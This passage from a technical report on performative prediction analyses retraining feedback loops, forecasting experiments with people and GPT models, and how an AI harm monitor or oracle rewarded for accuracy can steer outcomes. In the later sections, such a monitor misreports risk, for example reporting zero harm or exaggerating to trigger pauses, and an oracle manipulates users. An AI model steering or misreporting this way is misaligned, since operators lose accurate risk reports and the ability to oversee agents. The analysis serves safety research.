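Changing the model by 1 unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining from any starting point converges to a single stable model, meaning one that training would choose again on the data it produced.

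When the monitor forecasts a single number and the loss is squared error, γ equals β and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is again that b lies between −1 and 1. This condition does not depend on the sign of b, so the theorem gives no guarantee for either −1.25 or 1.25, although damping makes the forecasts settle when b is −1.25 and not when it is 1.25.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is not met. In one example, the current parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the new parameter. Plotted against the new parameter, this loss is a straight line, with no valley. If θ starts even slightly above 0, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, then back to −1, and so on, for any positive ε, however small.

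Later work loosens the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses a different measure of sensitivity, so the loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters, which it rarely is for a neural network. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that change partly for reasons unrelated to the model. If α measures the part that doesn't depend on the model, the multiplier falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ, so the model's own influence can be stronger without preventing retraining from settling down.

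### A stable model is not always the best one

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version with numbers added for this report, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25. Its prediction of 0.75 matches the true probability, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts about 0.83 when the true probability is about 0.77, but its average squared error is lower, at about 0.183, because the higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin more predictable.

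The two models are close together if the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss is strongly convex, but otherwise they can be far apart. The perfectly calibrated but uninformative forecasts that Perdomo described can even have the highest error of any available forecast. Suppose an event is certain after any forecast above 0.5, impossible after any forecast below 0.5, and 50% likely after a forecast of exactly 0.5. The forecast of 0.5 is correct and has an average squared error of 0.25, while every other forecast has a smaller error.

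"Optimal" here means only that the loss is minimised. Training a monitor to minimise prediction error does not favour a predictable 5 percent harm rate over a predictable 95 percent rate. Perdomo points out that the loss can include the outcome itself, so a designer could penalise harm as well as error.

### Finding a stable model when reactions are strong

When a forecast is a single number and the reaction map has no jumps, a forecaster can find a self-consistent forecast even if the reaction is strong. The forecaster announces 0.5, sees whether the outcome is higher or lower, and keeps halving the range that contains a self-consistent forecast. There is probably no comparably fast method for models with many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete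 when the multiplier is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. Its hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone.

The result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. The difficulty comes from combining that response with the requirement that each parameter lie between 0 and 1. Without that requirement, solving a set of linear equations would give the answer.

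One of their proofs uses the same formula as damping. It starts with any hard fixed-point problem, with a map T, and lets the data respond to a model x by moving to (1 − λ)x + λT(x). This new map has the same fixed points as T, but its multiplier is barely above 1 when λ is small. A fast method for finding stable models to high enough precision would therefore also solve the original problem. So damping cannot be a general solution for models with many parameters, although it always works for a single number with b below 1.

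PPAD-completeness shows that a problem is hard only if PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithms, which nobody has proved. A better-known assumption of this sort, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, recently turned out to be false. It held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported on their blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered.

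Anagnostides and colleagues' results do not use this hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them. The researchers also prove a limit that needs no assumption about computing. In the worst case, any method that learns how the data react to a model only by choosing one and seeing what retraining would produce needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Choosing among several models at random

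These limits apply to finding one stable model, but a forecaster that can randomise has an easier task. Perdomo (2025) gives an efficient method for finding randomised forecasts that are right on average, however abruptly outcomes react to them. The error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so quadrupling the data halves it. The method shows how to find correct forecasts, which the 1954 proofs left open, but it assumes that forecasts affect only outcomes and not the evidence the forecaster sees. A monitored agent that learned to disguise risky actions would break that assumption.

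Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove this restriction and assume nothing about how the data react. Their method works with any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss eventually matches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that choosing at random among all the models the algorithm has deployed is stable, in the sense that no single model would have had a lower loss on the combined data. Removing the restriction matters because many decisions depend on cutoffs, where outcomes can jump. They cite evidence from schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help.

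The threshold monitor from earlier shows how useful this kind of stability is. It pauses an agent when its forecast of harm is above 30 percent, and pausing cuts the risk from 60 to 5 percent. If the monitor retrains only on the latest data, it forecasts 60 percent and pauses the agent, which lowers harm to 5 percent. It then forecasts 5 percent and stops pausing the agent, so harm returns to 60 percent and the cycle repeats. Harm averages 32.5 percent. If the monitor instead forecasts the average of all past outcomes, which is a no-regret method for squared error, its forecasts settle around 30 percent. They still keep crossing the threshold, and the monitor pauses about 54.5 percent of runs, the same share as with the random pauses described earlier.

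This mixture is stable because no fixed forecast would have done better on the combined data. But the actual risk is 60 percent after each forecast just below 30 percent and 5 percent after each forecast just above it. The forecasts are accurate only on average, and harm still occurs in 30 percent of runs.

Reaching a stable mixture can also take many deployments. For squared error, the no-regret method must deploy roughly twice as many models to halve the error. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method whose number of deployments grows roughly as d log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters, so halving the error adds only about d deployments. When the error must be small, no method can do much better in the worst case. Farina and Perdomo have in mind companies that collect hundreds of thousands of data points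 a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

That paper also shows that if the multiplier in the 2020 theorem is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives one stable model. This holds even when the multiplier is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. Both papers' guarantees require a loss that is convex in the parameters, so they don't cover a typical neural network. With billions of parameters, d deployments would be infeasible anyway.

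### What retraining learns

Hardt's 2026 paper is about what retraining leads to when the model's influence is strong. In the simplest version, the average outcome is s + b × prediction, where s is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. For the video service mentioned earlier, s might be video quality, and b might be how much a higher prediction adds to viewing time.

Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction to the squared error, a common technique called regularisation. Each round of retraining then gives

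new prediction = (s + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ),

which converges if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Even if b is 1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 brings the multiplier down to 0.75. The predictions settle at 2s, so they rank videos in order of quality. Without the penalty, the only self-consistent prediction would be −2s, which puts the best videos last.

Regularisation can therefore stabilise a reaction that damping cannot, but it also moves the fixed point. For the second team of reviewers, a penalty of δ = 1 makes the monitor settle on a forecast of about 21 percent, while harm occurs in about 42 percent of runs. Moving halfway led to the correct forecast of 30 percent. The regularised forecast might be acceptable for ranking agents by risk, but comparing it with a fixed threshold would be dangerous. An operator who knows b can recover the correct forecast from it.

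Even the ranking is reliable only if b is the same for every case. Suppose that, with a forecast of zero, deleting backups would cause harm 60 percent of the time and changing a password 40 percent. If reviewers respond strongly to warnings about backups (b = −0.9) and ignore warnings about passwords (b = 0), retraining without a penalty settles on forecasts of about 32 and 40 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but the action that is more dangerous without review has the lower score. An operator who moved reviewers to the highest-scoring actions would leave the backups less protected.

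### Several models that affect one another

Interactions between models can also keep retraining from settling down. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes these interactions with a table that shows how far each learner's best model can move when another learner's model changes by 1 unit. Retraining converges to a single set of stable models if the table's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the whole network eventually multiplies a disturbance each round.

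Suppose two companies' monitors watch the same agents, and each one-point increase in a monitor's forecast lowers the harm rate by 0.3 points in its own data and 0.8 points in the other's. Either monitor's forecasts would settle down if the other's stayed fixed. But if both retrain together and their forecasts are off by the same amount in the same direction, that error is multiplied by −1.1 each round, so it changes sign and grows. If both moved only halfway to their new forecasts each round, the factor would be −0.05 and the error would quickly shrink. If higher forecasts instead raised harm rates by the same amounts, the factor with full retraining would be 1.1, and the error would keep growing even with halfway moves.

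If the first monitor affected the second but the second didn't affect the first, the spectral radius would be 0.3 however strong the effect was. Earlier conditions often didn't reflect this because they combined all the influences into one number. In a ring of 100 learners, each of which affects only the next with strength 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5, while one earlier measure gives 5 and can't guarantee convergence. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases with a spectral radius above 1 in which every learner that sees only its own information keeps accumulating losses for a long time. These are worst cases, so a network with a spectral radius above 1 may still settle down.

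### A monitor that retrains on its own interventions

A monitor's interventions can also cause harm, and retraining may then converge on a forecast that doesn't show this. Suppose pausing an agent sometimes corrupts its work, so the harm rate is 5 + 0.8p percent when the forecast is p percent. Retraining settles at 25 percent, because b is only 0.8. That forecast is correct, and further retraining produces it again, but the monitor's reactions cause 20 of the 25 points. Fybish and Susnjak's mortality model carries the same risk, because its high scores can lead doctors to withdraw treatment.

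The random checks described earlier, in which the operator leaves a few runs alone, would reveal this. The harm rate in those runs doesn't depend on the forecast, so a monitor trained only on them learns the risk without intervention, which is fixed, and there is no feedback loop that needs to settle. The monitor then has to estimate separately how a pause would change that risk.

If the monitor also trains on runs in which it intervened, the untouched runs still weaken the loop. Giving the untouched runs 40 percent of the training weight would change the second team's multiplier from −1.25 to −0.75. But the forecast would then blend the harm rates with and without intervention, and wouldn't correctly describe either.

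Damping leaves the data unchanged but makes the monitor slower to adjust when an agent changes. If nobody reacts to its forecasts, a monitor that has averaged 1,000 monthly or daily outcomes needs another 1,000 to move halfway to a new harm rate. A fixed step of one half would move it halfway after one outcome, but the forecasts would diverge again if b were below −3.

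## Experiments with people and language models as forecasters

The forecasters so far have followed fixed rules, such as repeating the latest outcome or averaging all the past ones. Economists use learning-to-forecast experiments to study how people actually forecast. The participants' only task is to forecast a number, such as next period's price. A computer uses an equation to calculate the actual price from their average forecast, and the experimenters pay each participant according to the accuracy of their own forecast. The equation is a reaction map that the experimenters chose, so they know exactly which forecast is self-consistent.

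### The same slope with opposite signs

In February 2003, 78 people took part in such an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, which Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe in detail. The published version is *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Participants could earn up to half a euro per forecast. The researchers split them into 13 markets of six people, each lasting 50 periods. In six of the markets, a higher average forecast lowered the price, as when farmers who expect high prices grow more:

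price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

In the other seven, a higher average forecast raised the price, as when investors buy shares that they expect to go up:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope is about −0.95 in the first equation and +0.95 in the second, and in both the only self-consistent forecast is 60. Both slopes meet the condition for repeated forecasting to converge. If everyone had repeated the latest price, the gap from 60 would have halved about every 14 periods in either market. Participants knew roughly how their market worked and saw past prices and their own past forecasts. They did not see the equation or anyone else's forecasts.

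With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first and then settled close to 60, in most cases well before the tenth period. With positive feedback, participants agreed much sooner, but not on 60. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) gives the example of a market where participants agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three periods, and the price then drifted slowly above and below 60. In most of the seven markets, the swings seemed to be shrinking by the end. In two, the price hovered above 60, and it was unclear whether it would ever settle there.

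### Why a wrong forecast can pay well

A participant's pay fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7. If all six participants forecast 30, the price before noise is about 31.4 with positive feedback, and each earns about 96 percent of the maximum, whereas with negative feedback the price is about 88.6 and nobody earns anything. If everyone's forecast is d away from 60, it misses the price by d/21 with positive feedback and by 41d/21 with negative feedback. People in the positive-feedback markets therefore had very little evidence that they were wrong. After allowing for personal differences such as age, Heemeijer and colleagues found that participants in four of those seven markets earned more than participants in the negative-feedback markets as a whole.

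The sign of the feedback also changes the effect of a cautious correction. If everyone moves their forecast 65 percent of the way to the latest price, the gap from 60 is multiplied each period by −0.27 with negative feedback and by 0.97 with positive feedback, according to the damping formula in the previous section. Within a few periods, the gap nearly closes with negative feedback but hardly narrows with positive feedback.

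In the positive-feedback markets, most people followed trends instead. If the price had just risen by 1, they added about 0.67 to their next forecast on average, whereas people in the negative-feedback markets added nothing. Trend-following is fairly accurate with positive feedback, because when everyone forecasts a rise, the price rises. Hommes reproduces both patterns with a model in which people try several simple rules and switch to whichever has recently forecast best. Trend-following becomes the most common rule with positive feedback, and partial correction does with negative feedback. Strong trend-following can destabilise a market that would otherwise converge. If everyone forecast the latest price plus more than 1.05 times its latest change, the swings around 60 would grow.

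### Central banks in the laboratory

A central bank can weaken positive feedback by raising interest rates when inflation rises. In *Managing self-organization of expectations through monetary policy*, Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues (2021) tested how strongly it has to react. They used the standard model and parameter values from the section on indeterminacy. They divided 144 participants into 24 economies of six people, who forecast inflation and the output gap for 50 periods. The bank's inflation target was 2 percent, which participants didn't know. The bank responded to actual inflation with one of four coefficients, each used in six economies.

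| Coefficient | Periods for a gap to halve | Reached the target | Settled elsewhere | Kept oscillating | Exploded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.005 | about 142 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.015 | about 46 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | about 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column is calculated from the paper's equations, assuming that everyone expects the latest inflation and output to continue. The other columns show the experiment's results. The economy that kept oscillating at a coefficient of 1 might also have exploded if one participant hadn't typed their two forecasts into the wrong boxes.

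Any coefficient above 1 satisfies the Taylor principle, so in theory the last three rules each allow only one bounded path. Yet inflation strayed about as far from the target at 1.005 as at 1. Judging by the second column, this may be because the pull towards the target at 1.005 is so weak that it would take far longer than 50 periods to work, and a few people extrapolating a trend can easily overcome it. In most of the economies that exploded, forecasts of inflation climbed until they hit an unannounced limit of 100 percent. This gives some support to Cochrane's complaint that economists rule out explosive paths without a good reason, although his paths require everyone to forecast correctly and these participants did not.

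Assenza and colleagues attribute the results to the sign of the feedback. Once the coefficient is above about 1.01, higher expected inflation leads the bank to raise interest rates enough to reduce output. If this effect is strong, trend-following forecasts do badly and people abandon them. In their model, an economy where everyone extrapolated trends strongly would explode even at a coefficient of 1.5. The bank therefore succeeds partly by changing how people forecast.

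In those economies, the bank responded to actual inflation. Pfajfar and Žakelj (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Monetary Policy Design*, compared this policy with one that responds to forecasts of inflation. According to the 2011 version of their paper, 216 students in 24 economies of nine people forecast inflation for 70 periods, and the inflation target was 3 percent. In three treatments, the bank responded to the participants' average forecast, with a coefficient of 1.35, 1.5 or 4. In the fourth, it responded to actual inflation, with a coefficient of 1.5.

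Inflation varied less when the bank responded to actual inflation. Among the forecast-based rules, inflation varied less with a coefficient of 4 than with 1.5 or 1.35, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Across all 24 economies, the standard deviation of inflation ranged from 0.24 to 5.83 percentage points. When Pfajfar and Žakelj tried a coefficient below 1 in a pilot, inflation quickly became extremely high and never came back down.

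All four rules in the main experiment are determinate, and in theory people can learn the correct forecasts under each. Evidently, a rule can meet both conditions and still perform poorly with real forecasters. Pfajfar and Žakelj found that participants changed their forecasting method about every four periods. More of them extrapolated trends when inflation was already swinging, which made the swings larger.

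This is a reason for an AI controller to respond to measured harm instead of relying only on evaluators' forecasts, unless waiting to measure the harm could allow permanent damage.

### Language models in the same markets

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the Amsterdam experiment with language models in place of people. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024, with the original price equations, six forecasters per market and 50 periods. The prompt closely followed the instructions given to people in 2003, including the description of how forecasts affect supply or demand. It asked for 30 to 50 words of reasoning, followed by a price.

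Every model received all past prices and its own past forecasts. The researchers also gave it 1, 3 or 5 of its earlier answers, including the reasoning, a setting they call memory. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, between 0.3 and 1.

With negative feedback and a memory of 3 or 5, GPT-4 brought the price to 60 in about 10 to 15 periods, nearly as fast as people. GPT-3.5 took about 25 periods, and its price swings sometimes grew before they shrank. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow bubbles and didn't converge, while GPT-4 quickly settled on a price slightly above 60. With a memory of 1, GPT-4 failed to converge in either kind of market, even though it still had access to every past price. Temperature had less effect.

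GPT-4's small error with positive feedback would have been hard for any forecaster to notice. If all six forecasters predict 65, the average price is about 64.8, which differs from the forecast by less than half the standard deviation of the noise. A forecaster would need about 18 periods of data for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

Like people, both models followed trends with positive feedback but not with negative feedback. With positive feedback, GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly. But the models' forecasting rules varied less than people's. This could matter more with negative feedback, where opposite mistakes cancel out. If three forecasters predict 30 and three predict 90, the average forecast and the price are both 60, but if all six predict 30, the price jumps to 88.6. If a company used six copies of one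 model as evaluators, their mistakes might cancel out much less than those of six people.

One of the GPT-3.5 bubbles also shows that an agent's stated reasoning may give no sign of a coming crash. The price stopped rising in period 39, when one agent started the crash by lowering its forecast by 2.5. That agent had just written that it expected the price to keep rising. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to the randomness of a high temperature setting.

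GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and they behaved so differently that neither is a good guide to newer models. A newer model might also recognise the Amsterdam experiment from its training data and answer 60 from memory, so a repeat would need new equations with a different fixed point.

### From prices to harm

Most harm monitors resemble the negative-feedback markets, where people and GPT-4 both found the self-consistent forecast within about 15 periods. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only one negative slope, −0.95, and a linear response. It didn't test stronger reactions from reviewers, like those of the second team in the previous section, whose slope was −1.25, or a monitor that pauses every agent above a fixed threshold.

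The positive-feedback markets suggest a risk with monitors whose interventions do damage. In the earlier example where pausing an agent sometimes corrupts its work, the harm rate is 5 + 0.8p percent and the self-consistent forecast is 25 percent. If evaluators all forecast 35 percent, harm occurs in 33 percent of runs. With 200 runs a month, the observed rate varies by about 3 points by chance, so the evaluators would look accurate even though the extra pauses caused extra harm.

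Prices are also much easier to learn from than harm. Participants saw a new price every period, with noise of about half a point. If an agent causes serious harm once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 200 runs has about an 82 percent chance of containing no serious harm. Evaluators would have no smooth series to extrapolate, so they might not follow trends, but they would also have little data to correct their forecasts. The computer's response never changed in the laboratory, whereas human reviewers get tired or stop trusting the forecasts, and agents may learn what reviewers look for.

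For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence about how forecasters behave in a feedback loop than about how a deployed monitor would perform. None of them involves forecasting harm by an AI agent. To study that, researchers could give agents batches of 200 office tasks on a simulated network, with prompts that make the agents careless enough to cause damage often. Before each batch, six forecasters would predict the share of tasks that end in damage, and reviewers would check more tasks when the average forecast was higher.

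The experimenters could vary the review rule to produce a gentle negative slope, a slope steeper than −1 or a jump at a threshold. In another version, interrupting a task could cause damage, which would make the slope positive. Each version would need teams of people, teams of copies of one model and teams of different models. Comparing the teams would test whether copies are less stable because they make the same mistakes. Leaving a random tenth of the tasks unreviewed would measure how dangerous the agents were without review.

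Halfway through, the experimenters could secretly switch to a more dangerous agent to see how quickly the forecasters revise their settled forecasts. They would need to count the damaged tasks as well as score the forecasts, because the people in Amsterdam who all forecast 30 were earning nearly full pay.

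## How a forecaster scored on accuracy can gain by steering outcomes

The participants in Amsterdam earned more for accurate forecasts, but each was one of six, so raising a forecast by 1 point moved the price by only about 0.16 points. A monitor whose forecast alone decides whether an agent keeps running has much more influence. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it can raise its score by forecasting better or by making the outcome easier to forecast.

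### Why predictable outcomes score well

A common scoring rule is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. A forecast p scores −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, so the best possible score is 0. If the event has probability q whatever anyone forecasts, the expected score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster does best by reporting p = q. The remaining penalty, q(1 − q), comes from the event's own uncertainty, and a forecaster without influence can't reduce it.

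A forecaster that can influence an outcome can improve its expected score by making the outcome more predictable. When a forecast p is self-consistent, the outcome's probability is also p, so the expected score is −p(1 − p). That is −0.25 at 0.5 but only about −0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. If all three forecasts were self-consistent, a forecaster that maximised its score would avoid 0.5, but it would score equally well with either of the other two, even if one was much worse for people. The startup founder's oracle would likewise score the same at 0.1 and 0.9.

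Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never scores best. They also give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction map is

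f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would come true. But none of these gets the best Brier score. Announcing that a run is certain makes a run about 95 percent likely and scores −0.054, compared with −0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9. An AI that maximised its score would therefore cause a run at a bank that an honest forecast of 0.1 would probably have left standing.

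### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

As the earlier example of the biased coin showed, a forecaster can gain by misreporting even if only one forecast is self-consistent. With a reaction map f, the expected Brier score is

−f(p)(1 − p)² − (1 − f(p))p².

Its slope, which shows how the score changes as the forecast rises, is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction map. The term 2(f(p) − p) is a correction that pushes the forecast towards the probability it produces. The term f′(p)(2p − 1) is the gain from steering. At a self-consistent forecast the correction is zero, but the gain from steering usually isn't. It disappears only if p is exactly 0.5 or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

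Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is then 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. At that forecast, the expected score has a slope of 0.2 × (−0.25) = −0.05, so a slightly lower forecast scores better. The slope at any p is 0.4 − 1.2p, which is zero at p = 1/3. Announcing 1/3 instead of 0.375 lowers the event's probability from 0.375 to about 0.367 and improves the forecaster's expected score from −0.2344 to −0.2333. This gain is so small that a developer comparing the two forecasts by trial and error would need about 150,000 outcomes for each before the difference reached twice its standard error.

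In other cases, the misreport is more serious. Suppose a monitor's interventions sometimes corrupt an agent's work, so harm occurs with probability 0.08 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast probability of harm. The honest forecast is 10 percent, which matches the resulting rate of harm, but a forecast of zero scores best. Forecasting zero lowers the rate of harm slightly, to 8 percent of runs, but the operator sees a reported risk of zero.

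When the reaction map is a straight line, the best-scoring forecast always moves the outcome's probability away from 50 percent. In the earlier reviewing example, where harm occurs with probability 0.3 × (1 − p), the best-scoring forecast is about 28 percent instead of the honest 23 percent. The exaggerated forecast prompts more review, which lowers the probability of harm from 23 to about 22 percent. A monitor that steers may therefore make harm rarer when it happens in fewer than half of runs, but it makes harm more common when it happens in more than half.

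The threshold monitor from earlier would exaggerate more. It pauses an agent when the forecast is above 0.3, and pausing cuts the risk to 5 percent. For an agent with a 20 percent risk, the honest forecast of 0.2 leaves the agent running and scores −0.16. A forecast just above 0.3 triggers a pause and scores about −0.11, because a paused agent is more predictable. With these numbers, the monitor would score best by getting every agent with a risk above about 13 percent paused, although the operator set the threshold at 30 percent.

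### How far off the forecast can be

Every strictly proper rule rewards misreporting on some reaction maps. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues start from a map on which every forecast comes true. Under a strictly proper rule, any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 then scores worse than some other forecast. They pick one such forecast and tilt the map slightly so that only it comes true. The scores barely change, so the other forecast still scores better. They also show that if a smooth reaction map were drawn at random from a broad class, the chance that the best-scoring forecast would be honest would be zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

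The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For the Brier score, their bound implies that the forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the steepest slope of the reaction map. The table applies this bound to straight-line maps. It also uses the fact that, for these maps, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1 once the slope is above 0.5.

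| Slope of the reaction map | Largest gap between forecast and outcome | Largest gap between forecast and honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 5 points | 50 points |

At a slope of 0.9, the forecast looks accurate because the outcome has followed it. If the honest forecast is 50 percent, a forecast of zero lowers the event's probability to 5 percent. An operator who compared forecasts with outcomes would find an error of only 5 points, even though the forecaster had moved the probability by 45. Simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues show the same rise and fall.

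They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reaction maps. The average error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, and the average distance from the honest forecast was equivalent to moving about 11. None of the maps came from a real forecasting system, so the results show that large errors are easy to produce but don't measure how common they are in practice.

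### Changing the score

Developers usually train language models with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. This score limits the gap between the forecast and the true probability to about 0.22 times the slope (the rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast), which is a tighter limit than the Brier score gives. It also imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. But when harm occurs with probability 0.08 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, a forecaster maximising the logarithmic score would still report about 6 percent while harm occurred in about 9 percent of runs.

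With two outcomes, a designer who knows the largest possible slope can make the error as small as desired, as Oesterheld and colleagues do with exponential rules. If the slope is at most 0.2, a rule that gives honest forecasters an expected score of e^(20p) keeps the error within 1 percentage point. Because this score rises with p, a forecaster choosing between self-consistent forecasts of harm would prefer the highest. A designer could avoid this by using e^(−20p), which has the same limit on error but gives the lowest of those forecasts the highest expected score.

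The drawback is that the penalty for a small error then varies greatly with the forecast. Under e^(−20p), the same error is penalized about 330 times as heavily at a forecast of 1 percent as at 30 percent, so a monitor would have little incentive to be accurate near the threshold for a pause. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, as when a monitor distinguishes between no harm, minor harm and severe harm, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

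In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan considers fining forecasters who fail an audit. In the example where the honest forecast is 0.375, an expected fine of 1.9 times the squared misreport would reduce the misreport from about 4 points to 1. Under Chan's assumptions, adding fines to a strictly proper score never eliminates the misreport completely. It is eliminated if forecasters are instead paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy and the audit is the only check on them, because they then gain nothing by steering the outcome. But the auditor has to know what the probability would have been without the forecast's influence, and Chan doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a fine on an algorithm. Developers could subtract a penalty during training, but they would still need to know that probability.

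### The worry about oracles

AI safety researchers first took up this problem because of oracles, AI systems that only answer questions and so looked like a safe way to use a very capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes him as warning that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make questions about it easier to answer.

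*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by the researcher Abram Demski, is about a company that builds a system to make accurate predictions. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* sorts the story's problems into several kinds. For example, stocks rise or fall because the system predicts they will, and the system has a reason to favour a bleak future if that future is predictable. In the story, part of the system also starts to think strategically and sometimes makes predictions worse for its own purposes, but training preserves that part because it is useful overall.

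Hudson and Treutlein give a more careful version of the argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. If there are several forecasts that would each come true if given, an oracle needs some way to choose between them. Asking it to choose the one that is best for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI the right values, which oracles were meant to avoid. They would prefer an oracle that ignores the effects of its answers when choosing them, which they call "consequence-blindness". They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it.

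### Why training on past data gives no reward for steering

Most forecasting models learn from past data. The outcomes happened before the model made its forecasts, so the forecasts could not have changed them. The steering term in the slope derived earlier is therefore zero, and training follows only the correction.

Ordinary training can ignore the steering term even on live data. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps that would have improved its score on the outcomes it was given, and it treats those outcomes as fixed even if the forecast helped cause them. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, it settles at the honest forecast of 0.375 rather than one third. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to a self-consistent forecast if it starts close enough and the outcome reacts weakly enough to the forecast. They also show that prediction markets settle near a self-consistent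 forecast if each trader has little weight.

No-regret methods, described earlier, can also reach honest forecasts, as long as regret is calculated by scoring every forecast against the outcomes that actually occurred. If each forecast is instead scored against the outcomes it would have caused, the method rewards steering.

None of these procedures uses scores to choose between self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, gradient descent would settle at 0.1 if it started below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it started above 0.6. These procedures are safer than an AI that deliberately makes the future predictable, but whether the bank suffers a run would still depend on the model's starting point.

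### Where that reply fails

The reply describes what training rewards, but a model's behaviour can depend on more than that. When a model is trained on past data, its answers cannot change the outcomes, so a model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can get the same score. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that such training does not determine what the model will do once people act on its forecasts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose ways to use highly capable predictors safely, but they assume a predictor that makes each forecast as accurate as it can without trying to make later ones easier. Demski points out in *Partial Agency* that a system could behave in this short-sighted way throughout training while having less short-sighted aims.

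A model may also search for its answer by comparing the scores it expects from different possible forecasts. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model doing this can take the forecasts' effects into account, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. A developer could add such a search without meaning to encourage steering, for example by having a monitor write 20 candidate forecasts and asking a second model which would score best.

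Hudson writes that steering could also arise from selection among models, including through economic competition, or from training methods other than gradient descent. Suppose two companies sell monitors for the agent whose harm rate is 0.08 + 0.2p. One monitor reports 10 percent, which matches the resulting harm rate, and scores −0.09 on average. The other reports zero and scores −0.08. A customer who tried each on 5,000 runs and chose by score would probably buy the second monitor, which never warns of harm.

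The same problem could arise with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Outcomes are still fixed for past questions, but when a forecast can affect the outcome of a live question, the reward reflects both the forecast's accuracy and its influence. Training would then follow the whole slope, including the steering term. A gain as small as the one from reporting one third instead of 0.375 might be hard to distinguish from noise, but the gain from making an uncertain outcome nearly certain would be obvious after a few tries.

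### Experiments with hidden incentives

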